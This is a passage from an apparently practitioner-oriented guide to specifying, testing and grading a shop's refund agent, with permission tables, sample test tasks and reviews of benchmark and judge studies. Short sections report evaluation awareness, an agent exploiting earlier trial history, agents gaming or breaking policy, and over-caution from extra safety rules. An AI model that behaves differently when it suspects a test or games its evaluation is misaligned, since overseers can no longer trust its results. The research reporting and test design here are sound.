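With explicit authorisation, the tool requires proof that a person has allowed a particular action. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The shop can use a simpler method. When a staff member approves a $140 refund, the approval system issues a single-use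 code for that order and amount. The refund tool requires this code, so it won't issue a refund just because a customer or an agent claims that a manager approved it.

Some limits can't be written as code. No simple rule can detect condescension in a reply, and IMDA accepts that a model may be the best safeguard against harms that take many forms. The shop still needs written instructions about tone and a way to check that the agent follows them.

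### Selecting the context

Once the limits are set, the team decides what context to give the model. In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) tried to measure how much this context matters. He built agents for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and changed the context while keeping the model fixed within each setting. The poor version had a vague role, weak guidance on tools and few facts. The structured version had a clear role, well-defined tools and relevant reference material. A hardened version added rules about when to refuse, escalate or ask for confirmation, and separated trusted instructions from untrusted text. The study covered 300 conversations of 25 turns each.

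| Average result | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Tool-use score | 3.46 | 6.25 | 5.82 |
| Safety score | 3.15 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| Critical failures per conversation | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

Critical failures fell by about two-thirds when the context became structured, while the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) rose by only about 10%. Scores fell slightly with the extra safety rules in the hardened version, perhaps because the agents became too cautious, although differences this small could also be due to chance. This is another reason not to rely on adding many prohibitions to a prompt.

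The exact figures call for some caution because Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, and his own evaluation software scored the conversations using model judges. The poor context also had many faults, so the experiment can't show which repair helped most. It is still good evidence that a carelessly prepared context can make a strong model perform much worse.

Selecting context includes deciding what to leave out. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees kept the context as small as possible to avoid confusing the agent, and 73.1% in the survey thought it effective to supply information as the task needs it. Old documents are a particular problem. IMDA reports that an agent Cyber Sierra built to fill in security questionnaires made mistakes because it drew on expired policies. The team labelled the documents with versions and expiry dates so that only current ones reached the agent. The refund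 shop has the same problem whenever it changes its policy. Code should pick the version that applied on the date of the order, rather than leaving the model to choose.

The refund agent also doesn't need card numbers or records of the customer's other purchases. If they never enter the context, no message can get the agent to reveal them.

### Capturing what experts have not written down

The refund policy contains only part of what experienced staff know. They may know, for example, that one courier often marks parcels as delivered a day early, so a claim on day 15 is really on time. A new employee would learn this by asking a colleague, but an agent won't unless someone writes it down or gives the agent a way to ask.

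In Lyu and colleagues' survey, the highest-rated practice was turning recurring knowledge of this kind into reusable skills, which 83.8% considered effective. Almost as many (83.5%) favoured having the agent pause and ask a person when it lacks the knowledge to continue. Neither figure measures how much these practices improve an agent.

*Mise en Place for Agentic Coding* (Zigler, 2026) describes a five-hour programming contest in which most teams started coding within 15 minutes, while Zigler spent about two hours preparing. He had worked in education, and he dictated his views on how students learn for about 20 minutes so that his agents could use them to build a tutor. He also wrote a specification and split the work into 64 small tasks. Four agents then built the product in parallel, and its basic structure needed no rework. This was one practitioner at one event, with no comparison group,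 and Zigler says his expertise may explain the result as well as his method does.

Discussing past cases with experts is more useful than asking them to explain their rules, because they often just repeat the written policy. The shop could give two experienced staff members the same 30 borderline requests, have them decide separately, and then ask about the ones on which they disagree, including what fact would have changed each decision. The answers can go into the specification, and the cases can become test tasks.

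### Tool descriptions and error messages

A model chooses its tools largely from their names and descriptions, so writing them is part of designing the agent's behaviour. A good description covers what the tool does, when to use it, what information it needs, what it changes and how it can fail. For the refund tool, it might read: "This tool pays one refund to the original payment method. The refund moves real money and cannot be reversed. Use this tool only after the identity tool returns a match. It requires an order number, the items and an amount."

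Bousetouane found a moderate correlation (0.47) between the quality of tool descriptions and how well agents used tools. Other parts of the context improved at the same time, so the descriptions may be only part of the cause. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and advise a standard format without persuasive language. This matters most when a company connects tools from outside suppliers, who have an interest in making their own tools sound best.

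Error messages deserve the same care because the model reads them before choosing its next step. "No refund issued. The total would be $140 and the limit is $100. Request staff approval" gives the model the outcome, the reason and a permitted next action, while "Error 422" gives it none of these. If the response to a payment request is lost, the message should make clear that the payment's status is unknown and that repeating the request is safe. Otherwise the agent may assume that the payment succeeded or failed. The experiment by Wang, An and colleagues showed that a failed action in the history slightly worsens later steps, but it did not compare different wordings. Advice about wording is therefore engineering judgement, and a team should test its messages on its own tasks.

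### Plan previews, pause and undo

People also need ways to direct the agent while it works. For *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 agents that operate screens and websites, and refined their findings with eight practitioners. They then watched 20 people book holiday homes or shop online while a researcher posed as the agent. Their list of 21 design considerations includes controls for reviewing and editing a plan, pausing the agent, taking over from it, returning to an earlier step and giving permission for high-impact actions. The study did not measure whether any of these controls reduces mistakes.

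The refund agent can give customers a one-sentence preview before payment, since most wouldn't want to read a full plan. It might say, "I'll refund $60 for the kettle to the card you paid with. Is that right?" The customer can then catch a wrong item or amount while it's still easy to fix. When the agent needs staff approval, the preview should also give the reason for the refund and the relevant part of the policy. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent similarly explains complicated commands in plain language before asking a user to approve them.

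Pausing has to stop the next tool call as well as the text on the screen. It should also show what the agent has already done, so that staff who take over know whether the refund has been sent. Undo is the hardest control to provide because the shop can't easily recover a refund once it has reached the customer's bank. Holding each refund for an hour would let staff cancel mistakes, but it would also make every honest customer wait longer. With a $100 limit, the shop might reasonably do without the hold, but raising the limit would make the hold more worthwhile.

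### The refund agent's specification

The shop can now fit its decisions on one page, with illustrative thresholds.

| Part | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Job | Decide refund requests for delivered orders under the policy in force on the order date |
| Success | Eligible customers get one correct refund and an accurate confirmation. Others get no refund, a correct explanation and a route to staff |
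| Pass to staff | Refunds above $100, damage reports one to three days late, a third refund to one customer in 30 days, failed identity checks and anything the policy does not cover |
| Never | Split a refund to avoid the limit, promise money before payment, alter an order or reveal another customer's data |
| Autonomy | Free to choose questions and wording. Code fixes the order of identity check, payment and confirmation |
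| Context | The conversation, one order record, one version of the policy and short notes from experienced staff |
| User controls | Customer confirms the item and amount. Staff can pause one run or all runs, and take over with the full record |
| Owner | The head of customer service, who answers for the agent's decisions |

The permission table then connects each action to the mechanism that enforces it.

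| Action | Permission | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order and policy | Allowed | Harness supplies both, and the agent has no search tool |
| Verify identity | Three attempts per run | Identity tool counts attempts and then locks |
| Refund up to $100 in total on an order | Allowed after an identity match | Refund tool checks the match, the order, earlier refunds and a daily ceiling of $50,000 |
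| Refund more than $100 in total | Staff approval | Refund tool requires a single-use code for that order and amount |
| Send a confirmation | Allowed after payment | Confirmation tool copies the amount from the payment record and sends nothing if there is no record |
| Change an order, address or payment method | Never | Agent has no tool or credentials for this |
| Change its own instructions, limits or logs | Never | Agent has no write access to them |

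The third column is worth checking line by line, because an entry such as "the prompt forbids it" means the shop has only instructed the model and hasn't yet enforced anything. Some parts of the specification do depend on the model's judgement, such as explaining a refusal correctly or recognising a case that the policy doesn't cover, and these most need testing. The daily ceiling guards against many small refunds, each within the limit, adding up to a large loss before anyone notices.

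### What Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies ask of a deployer

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

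IMDA asks deployers to assess an agent's risks before building it and to limit those risks through its design. The assessment covers how much harm an error could do, including whether anyone can reverse it, and how likely an error is, given the agent's autonomy and exposure to outside systems. Deployers should name the people responsible, require approval at significant points and check that human oversight still works over time. They should also test the agent, release it gradually and monitor it. Users should know what the agent can do, what data it can see and what they remain responsible for.

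The Five Eyes guidance is stricter about which jobs are suitable. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May on behalf of six agencies. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Each agent should have its own verified identity, and the system should check that it is authorised to make each request. A human should approve high-impact actions in advance. Deployers should expand an agent's freedom in stages, keep logs that the agent can't alter and plan for an attacker taking control of it. Until security methods mature, the agencies would put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

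Neither document gives measured evidence that these steps reduce incidents. IMDA's case studies show that companies can apply its advice, but most describe a company's own product or internal system.

Neither document clearly permits or rules out the refund agent. It moves money and handles personal data, so a strict reader of the Five Eyes guidance might say that it should not exist. The shop could reply that a narrow tool with a $100 limit makes the task low-risk, though the daily ceiling still allows a loss of $50,000. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, which is how the refund agent works. To follow either document closely, the shop would have to add to its one-page specification a separate identity for the agent in the payment system, so that the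 logs distinguish its refunds from staff refunds, and a rehearsed plan for cutting off the agent's access.

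## Writing test tasks and building the test environment

With the specification written, the shop can start testing whether the agent follows it. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though teams often delay because they think they need hundreds. A small suite is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Later on, detecting an improvement of a few percentage points takes more and harder tasks.

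### From past failures to a first suite

The easiest test tasks to find are the checks that engineers already do by hand. Once a product is live, the team can find more in its bug tracker and support queue, and should start with the failures that hurt users most. The refund agent isn't live yet, but the shop can draw tasks from its staff's handling of past requests, such as refunds that a manager later reversed, complaints about unfair refusals and borderline requests on which two experienced employees disagreed.

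Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently agree on whether a trial passed. If a customer in a draft task reports damage late but claims that an employee promised her a refund, one expert might refuse the refund and the other might ask staff to look into the promise. The team then has to decide what the rule is or remove the claim from the task. The agent must also be able to find out every requirement the grader checks. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building a Linux kernel, an agent could fail because the tests required a script to be saved in a particular place that the instructions didn't specify.

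Each task also needs a reference solution, a known set of actions that passes every grader. It shows that the task is possible and that the graders work, but only if the team runs it in the environment where it will test the agent. *Veritas* (2026) ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, and 22 failed their own tests. It attributed the failures to its own set-up and excluded those tasks. Without this check, anyone testing an agent in that set-up would have blamed the agent for failing them. *Veritas* also ran damaged versions of the reference solutions, for example with the last effective line removed, to see whether the tests would reject them. The shop can do the same with a solution that pays the refund but never sends the confirmation.

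The suite should include cases where the agent ought not to act. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it needed both questions that called for a search and questions the model could answer from memory, because testing only the first kind would have favoured a model that searched for everything. Similarly, an agent that refunds everyone would get a perfect score on a refund suite containing only valid claims.

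Tasks that call for no action are easy to pass by accident, though. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in tau-bench, the forerunner of tau2-bench, because the tasks it passed required the database to end up unchanged. A refusal task therefore has to require something positive, such as a correct explanation.

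A first suite of 30 tasks might have 12 ordinary refunds, nine requests the agent should refuse and nine it should pass to staff. This mix over-represents difficult requests, so the overall score won't predict the agent's success rate with real customers.

### Three tasks for the refund agent

The test clock in these tasks always starts on 20 March. Otherwise a claim that was five days old when the team wrote the task would be past the deadline a month later.

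| Part | Ordinary refund | Refusal | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | One order with a $60 kettle and a $25 toaster, delivered on 15 March. No earlier refunds | One order with a $45 blender, delivered on 8 February. No earlier refunds | One order with a $140 coffee machine, delivered on 14 March. No earlier refunds |
| What the customer wants | A refund for the kettle, which arrived cracked | A refund for the blender, which arrived with a broken lid | A refund for the coffee machine, which arrived dented and won't turn on |
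| How the customer behaves | Opens with "my kettle came broken". Gives the order number and postcode only when asked. Agrees to a correct preview and objects to a wrong one | Passes the identity check. After a refusal, asks twice for an exception as a loyal customer, then gives up | Passes the identity check. On hearing that staff must approve, suggests $100 now and $40 later |
| Required result | One $60 refund to the original card and one confirmation for $60 | No refund. The agent explains that the 14-day deadline passed on 22 February and says how to reach staff | No refund yet. The staff queue holds one request with the order, the amount and the reason. The customer knows that staff will decide |
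| Automatic failure | Any refund for the toaster, or payment before the customer agrees | Any refund, or a promise of one | Any payment, a refusal, or a promise that staff will approve |
| Reference solution | Verify identity, preview the refund, pay, confirm | Verify identity, explain the deadline, give the staff contact, repeat the refusal politely | Verify identity, explain the limit, request approval, say what happens next, stop |

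The first task includes a toaster to catch an agent that refunds the whole order. In the escalation task, the customer's suggestion tests the agent's judgement alone, because the refund tool would accept the first payment. The trial ends at the approval checkpoint. A separate task can start with approval granted and test whether the agent pays exactly $140.

### Simulated customers and services

In a trial, a language model usually plays the customer. This simulated user receives the goal, facts and behaviour set out in the task, and answers the agent one message at a time. Simulated services, called mocks, replace the real tools.

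*Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a company's test system, describes tools that each have a real version and a mock that returns a fixed or locally generated response. The tests run whenever someone proposes a code change. The results were clear when all the tests passed or all failed, but most fell in between. The engineer attributed much of this to carelessly written test prompts and mock responses, and did not yet trust the tests enough to let them block a change.

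A mock that returns a fixed response is good enough for looking up a help article but not for paying a refund. If it always returns "refund issued", it will accept the same refund twice and leave no record for the grader to check. The shop should run its real refund tool against a pretend payment provider that stores each payment. The provider should also be able to fail on request, for example by paying the customer but losing the response, so the team can check that retrying doesn't pay the customer twice.

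Every trial needs to start with a fresh copy of the database and no files or messages from earlier trials. If a $60 refund from one trial stayed in the database, a grader that checks for exactly one $60 refund would pass the next trial even if the agent did nothing. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the history of code changes from previous trials. Sharing a machine between trials can also lower scores. If ten trials fail because the machine ran out of memory, those failures don't measure how well the agent works.

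Agents with web access can come across their own test questions and answers on public websites, as the logs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) show. The refund agent can't browse, so the shop only needs to keep the criteria and reference solutions out of anything the harness loads.

The simulated customer can also spoil a trial. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users separately from agents because the users sometimes leak information, invent facts or end the conversation early. If the kettle customer gives the order number and postcode in the first message, the trial no longer tests whether the agent asks for them. Engineers should read some transcripts just to check the customer's side.

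### How simulated users compare with people

Two research teams have replaced tau-bench's simulated customers with people while keeping the agent the same. For the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with them. The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

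The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models were bad at following the task's instructions.

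*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used only 18 retail tasks but compared more kinds of people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, talked to an agent running on GPT-4o. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, which a team could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent.

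The 18 tasks were spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. Its average with American participants was fairly close, at 45.2%, but the gap was much larger on some tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated trials, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people, and on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8%. Some of the second difference is probably chance, because an agent can fail a task five times in a row through bad luck. Within the American average, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

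The causes of failure differed as well. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones. In the human conversations, the person had usually misunderstood the instructions or only partly followed them. A shop that studied only simulated failures might focus on improving the agent's tool calls when its main problem is customers who quote the wrong order number.

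Participants in both studies were paid to act as customers and didn't have the problems they described. Real customers know their own problem better than someone who has just read about it, but they may also be angrier. The studies are therefore better evidence that simulated customers are unrealistic than of how inaccurate a particular shop's test results will be.

Making the simulator more realistic isn't simple either. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, and the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. For the shop, this could mean asking ten employees from outside the project to spend an afternoon playing customers.

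### When the task is wrong

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% within days, although the model hadn't changed. The benchmark asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's maintainers, explains the rise. Replacing their standard harness with Claude Code raised the score to 78%. The rest came from removing one task that depended on a dataset no longer online and marking eight tasks as correct after checking them by hand.

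The maintainers had run every task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those results implied. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Few people would have noticed this when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%, because most trials failed for other reasons. A team therefore has to recheck its graders as its agent improves. The harness accounted for 36 of the 53 points, which is a good reason to test the agent in the harness that customers will use.

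Tau-bench had more basic faults. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found reference solutions that broke the benchmark's own policy. In one airline task, the policy allowed compensation for a delay only after the agent had changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted neither, yet the reference solution paid $150, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Some instructions were also too vague, such as one telling the customer to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file. Because of this audit, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks from its tests.

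Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks and tested three models again.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first, so a company using the original tasks to choose a model would have made a different choice than one using the revised tasks. These models are old, so the figures don't measure what agents can do now, but they do show how much a faulty test can mislead.

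*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a second audit, made without knowledge of the first, which found a similar total of 25 faulty tasks out of 50. Nine had answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing them raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The audit started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so mistakenly removing a few difficult but fair ones would also have raised the score. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, which suggests that most of the faults were real but that some depend on judgement.

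Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a tau2-bench conversation in which a customer asked for the total cost of her remaining flights. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the grader checked for "1628". *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports a manual review of all 580 of its tasks, 101 of which had to be corrected.

The best warning sign of a broken task is that the agent never passes it. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually broken. A task is also suspect if stronger models fail it more often than weaker ones. In either case, someone should read the transcripts and try the task. *SentinelBench* (2026) reports that its developers attempted most of the tasks themselves, then ran agents repeatedly and corrected the tasks until few new problems appeared.

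Models can help find faulty tasks. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for them, GPT-5 caught 92% of those the researchers had identified and Claude caught 96%. But roughly a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged and a quarter of those Claude flagged were not faulty by the researchers' standard, so a person has to make the final decision.

### How tests differ from live use

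Even a task without faults can be unrealistic if its data is too clean. Engineers who build a test database from scratch will probably give every customer one account and every order a correct delivery date. A real shop has duplicate accounts, misspelled names and parcels that the courier marked as delivered but left in a van. It is better to copy real records and replace the personal details, but keep the errors.

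The team can also add disturbances to the tests. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models while making tool calls fail at random, changing the format of the data and rewording the instructions. Most models handled the failures and new formats well, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. The shop should therefore write several versions of each complaint, preferably using phrases from real ones.

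A test suite can also easily leave out customers who argue. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 tau-bench tasks in which the customer pressed for something the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores. This is why the customer in the refusal task asks twice more.

Tests also leave out what staff know but haven't written down. For example, one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, so a claim that appears to be made on day 15 may be on time. Engineers who don't know this might write a task that requires the agent to treat the claim as late and pass it to staff. An agent that passed this test would then delay an honest customer's refund. The people who handle refunds should therefore write or review the tasks, even if engineers build the environment.

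A harder problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it believes someone is checking, or badly because it believes its actions have no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that the size and direction of the effect vary between models, and that a model may not mention that it suspects a test.

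*SayDo* (2026) tested how models respond to hazardous instructions for robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a model might be more suspicious when the danger is obvious, and the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. Realistic names, dates and order numbers are sensible precautions, but only live monitoring can check whether the refund agent treats real customers as it treated simulated ones.

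### Separate suites for progress and regression

Anthropic recommends separate test suites for checking whether an agent is learning to do new things and whether it can still do the old ones. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent mostly fails, such as a partial return of an order paid for with a gift card and two cards. A regression suite contains tasks it already passes, so its score should stay near 100%, and any drop suggests that a change has broken something.

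Combining regression and capability scores can hide new failures. Suppose the refund agent passes all 30 regression tasks and 4 of 20 capability tasks, or 68% overall. After a change, it passes 27 regression tasks and 10 capability tasks, or 74% overall. The combined score has improved, but the agent now gets three kinds of routine request wrong.

Once the agent passes a capability task reliably, the team should move it to the regression suite and write a harder one. Otherwise the capability suite becomes saturated, meaning the agent passes every task it reasonably could and the score can't rise further. Qodo, a code-review software company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't show the model's gains on longer work. When the score on CORE-Bench reached 95%, its maintainers stopped using it to measure progress and turned to a reserved set of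 different papers. They also pointed out that the original tasks were easier than real reproduction work because the benchmark left out code that took more than 45 minutes to run.

The shop should delete a regression task only if it duplicates another or a policy change has made it obsolete. If the deadline for reporting damage moves from 14 days to 60, the blender claim becomes valid, and the agent would fail an outdated test for paying it. Someone has to be responsible for maintaining the suite. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. In a small shop, one engineer could maintain the environment and the head of customer service could approve the answers.

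Most of the money spent on test tasks pays for people's time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that experienced developers spent more than 40 hours on each task in its coding benchmark. Refund tasks should take far less time because they can all share one database and one set of simulated services. The first few will be slow to build, but after that a new task may need only a different order, a different complaint and an agreed answer.

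Running the trials costs money too. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website's *Claude Code* page lists $87.16 for Opus 4.5 to attempt the hard version of CORE-Bench, while its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists $168.99 for the original harness, which scored much lower. These figures ignore discounts for reusing text the model has already processed. At these prices, ten trials of every task would cost about $870 with the cheaper harness. Refund conversations are much shorter than scientific computing jobs, so the shop can probably afford to run its regression suite after every change and save the larger capability suite for changes that might improve the score.

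## Grading outcomes with code, models and people

Each trial leaves a transcript and a test database, which graders turn into a score. Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, using a model judge where grading requires interpretation, and using people mainly to check that the automated graders work.

| | Code | Model judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Close to nothing per trial | Less than a cent with a small model | Several minutes of skilled time |
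| Speed | Usually under a second | Seconds | Minutes, once someone is free |
| Consistency | Same verdict every time | Usually the same verdict on a repeat | Two experts often disagree |
| Typical misses | Anything nobody wrote a check for | Forbidden actions in a smooth conversation | Details in long transcripts |

Grading with a model is much cheaper than grading with people. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) paid $5.10 for a small model to judge 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations twice each. At five minutes per conversation and $30 an hour, having a person read them all once would cost $5,400.

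### One refund transcript, graded three ways

Suppose a simulated customer sends a complaint copied from a real email, saying that her $60 kettle arrived cracked and gave her a slight electric shock. She asks for a refund and asks whether she has to send the kettle back. The agent verifies her identity and previews the refund. Once she agrees, it pays the refund and sends the confirmation. It then apologises and tells her the money will arrive within 24 hours, although the shop's policy says five working days.

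The code checks the database and the tool calls. The trial passes because the code finds an identity match before the payment, one $60 refund to the original card, no refund for the toaster in the same order, and a confirmation for the right amount.

The model judge gets the transcript, the policy and three questions. It passes the agent's tone, fails the statement about 24 hours because the policy contradicts it, and records that the agent never answered the question about returning the kettle. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting each one answer "unknown" instead of guessing when it lacks information.

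An experienced member of staff notices the electric shock. The shop may need to warn other buyers, but the specification has no rule about this, so neither automated grader checked for it. The shop can now add reports of shocks and injuries to the cases that go to staff, and write a task and a check for them.

### Outcome, path and partial credit

Anthropic found that requiring an exact sequence of tool calls is too rigid because agents find valid routes that the designers didn't expect. In one tau2-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

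The path still matters when it can do harm that the final state doesn't show. The refund in the kettle transcript is correct, but a customer who expects her money tomorrow may overdraw her account. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such problems in conversations that tau-bench had counted as successes. Across three models, including GPT-5, they found that 27–78% of the successes involved a violation, such as breaking a policy, misreporting data or ignoring what the customer had asked for. When they disqualified these trials, pass^4 fell from 18–58% to 2–24%.

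A GPT-5 judge made most of those decisions, and a single violation disqualified a trial, so the figures depend heavily on how strict the judge was. Rabinovich and colleagues, whom Im cites, found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed an airline's records broke its policy even though the final state was right. Their figure covers only actions, while Cao and colleagues also checked what the agent said.

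A sensible compromise is to grade the outcome and whether the agent's steps met a few constraints. The shop can require an identity match before payment without specifying how many questions the agent asks in between.

Partial credit shows how far a failed trial got. An agent that verifies the customer and identifies the right item but can't complete the payment has done better than one that fails at the first step. The shop could give one point each for the identity check, the decision, the payment and the confirmation. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) also uses a judge to decide which subgoal each step served and whether the step made progress.

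But averages of partial credit can mislead. A score of 75% could mean that three-quarters of customers got everything they needed, or that the agent completed three of the four steps for every customer and nobody got a refund. Partial credit is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for deciding whether to release a version. A forbidden action should also cancel any partial credit. If the agent reveals another customer's address, the trial should score zero, even if the agent handled the refund well.

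### Reading transcripts before writing graders

A team needs to know how its agent fails before it can decide which graders to write. In error analysis, someone who understands the job reads a sample of transcripts, both passes and failures, and describes the first thing that went wrong in each. The first error can cause later ones. For example, if the agent picks the wrong order, the amount and the confirmation will be wrong too, and counting these as three problems would exaggerate the trouble with payments.

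The reader then groups similar descriptions and counts them. Suppose the shop's engineers read 100 transcripts and find a problem in 40.

| First failure | Transcripts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives a payment date that isn't in the policy | 14 | Add a question for the model judge |
| Agent refunds the whole order instead of the damaged item | 11 | Add a code check on the refunded items |
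| Agent refuses a claim without saying how to reach staff | 8 | Add a code check for the staff contact |
| Simulated customer changes its story | 4 | Repair the simulator |
| Problems that occurred once | 3 | Keep a note, but add no grader yet |

Writing a grader for every unusual failure would be a mistake because graders also make errors. If 20 graders each wrongly fail 2% of good trials, and their errors are independent, about a third of good trials will fail at least one grader. However, failures so serious that the specification already prohibits them, such as revealing another customer's data, need graders from the start.

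*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed food and drink ordering agent whose grading rubric didn't match its failures. The judge model could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, but half of the 30 recurring problems that people found were in other areas, such as tracking the contents of the cart. In 220 generated conversations, the judge's notes described 114 problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and 113 of them were filed under brand voice. None affected the automated gate, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A better judge model would not have helped much, since the notes already described many of the problems.

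### How far to trust a model judge

In Im's study, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when run again, but it agreed with the benchmark's own check of the database only 56.2% of the time. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. In 11 conversations that people also examined, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protected. The judge passed all 11, while a simple rule caught them all by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened.

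This judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model. The strongest model Im tried still passed six of the 11. When Im also gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but became too strict, failing most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

Judges do much better on narrow questions. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports that a judge with specific rubrics matched human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, although all came from one model's work on 50 tasks. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with people on whether a coding agent had read certain files, but struggled to tell from a long log whether it had followed its instructions. "Did the agent state a payment date that differs from the policy?" is therefore a better question than "Did the agent follow the policy?"

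According to *BabelJudge* (2026), a judge comparing two transcripts may also favour the first or the longer one, and it may miss an invented tool or a wrong value in a tool call. The paper tests judges by deliberately damaging good transcripts. The shop can do the same by changing $60 to $600 in one call and checking whether its judge detects the error. Running each comparison in both orders will reveal any preference for the first transcript.

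### When experts disagree

Comparing a judge with people assumes that people agree. Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 conversations, each with the policy in front of them. They agreed in 84% of cases on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, and in 65% on whether it had complied with the policy. Agreement on compliance rose to 74% after they met to settle their criteria and labelled the conversations again.

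Even the 74% figure overstates agreement, because two people who both answer "compliant" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.69 for handling the request but only 0.31 for policy compliance, even after the meeting.

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them has missed something. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two annotators looked for defects in 80 conversations. One flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight conversations on which they differed, one had found a real defect that the other had missed, so a single annotator would probably have undercounted the defects.

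Pointing out a wrong amount is enough when a member of the shop's staff has overlooked it, but when two of them read the policy differently, the shop has to decide on the rule before any judge can agree with both.

### Validating a judge

The shop can check a judge against its own staff in six steps.

1. Choose one question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether every statement about the refund policy matches the policy.
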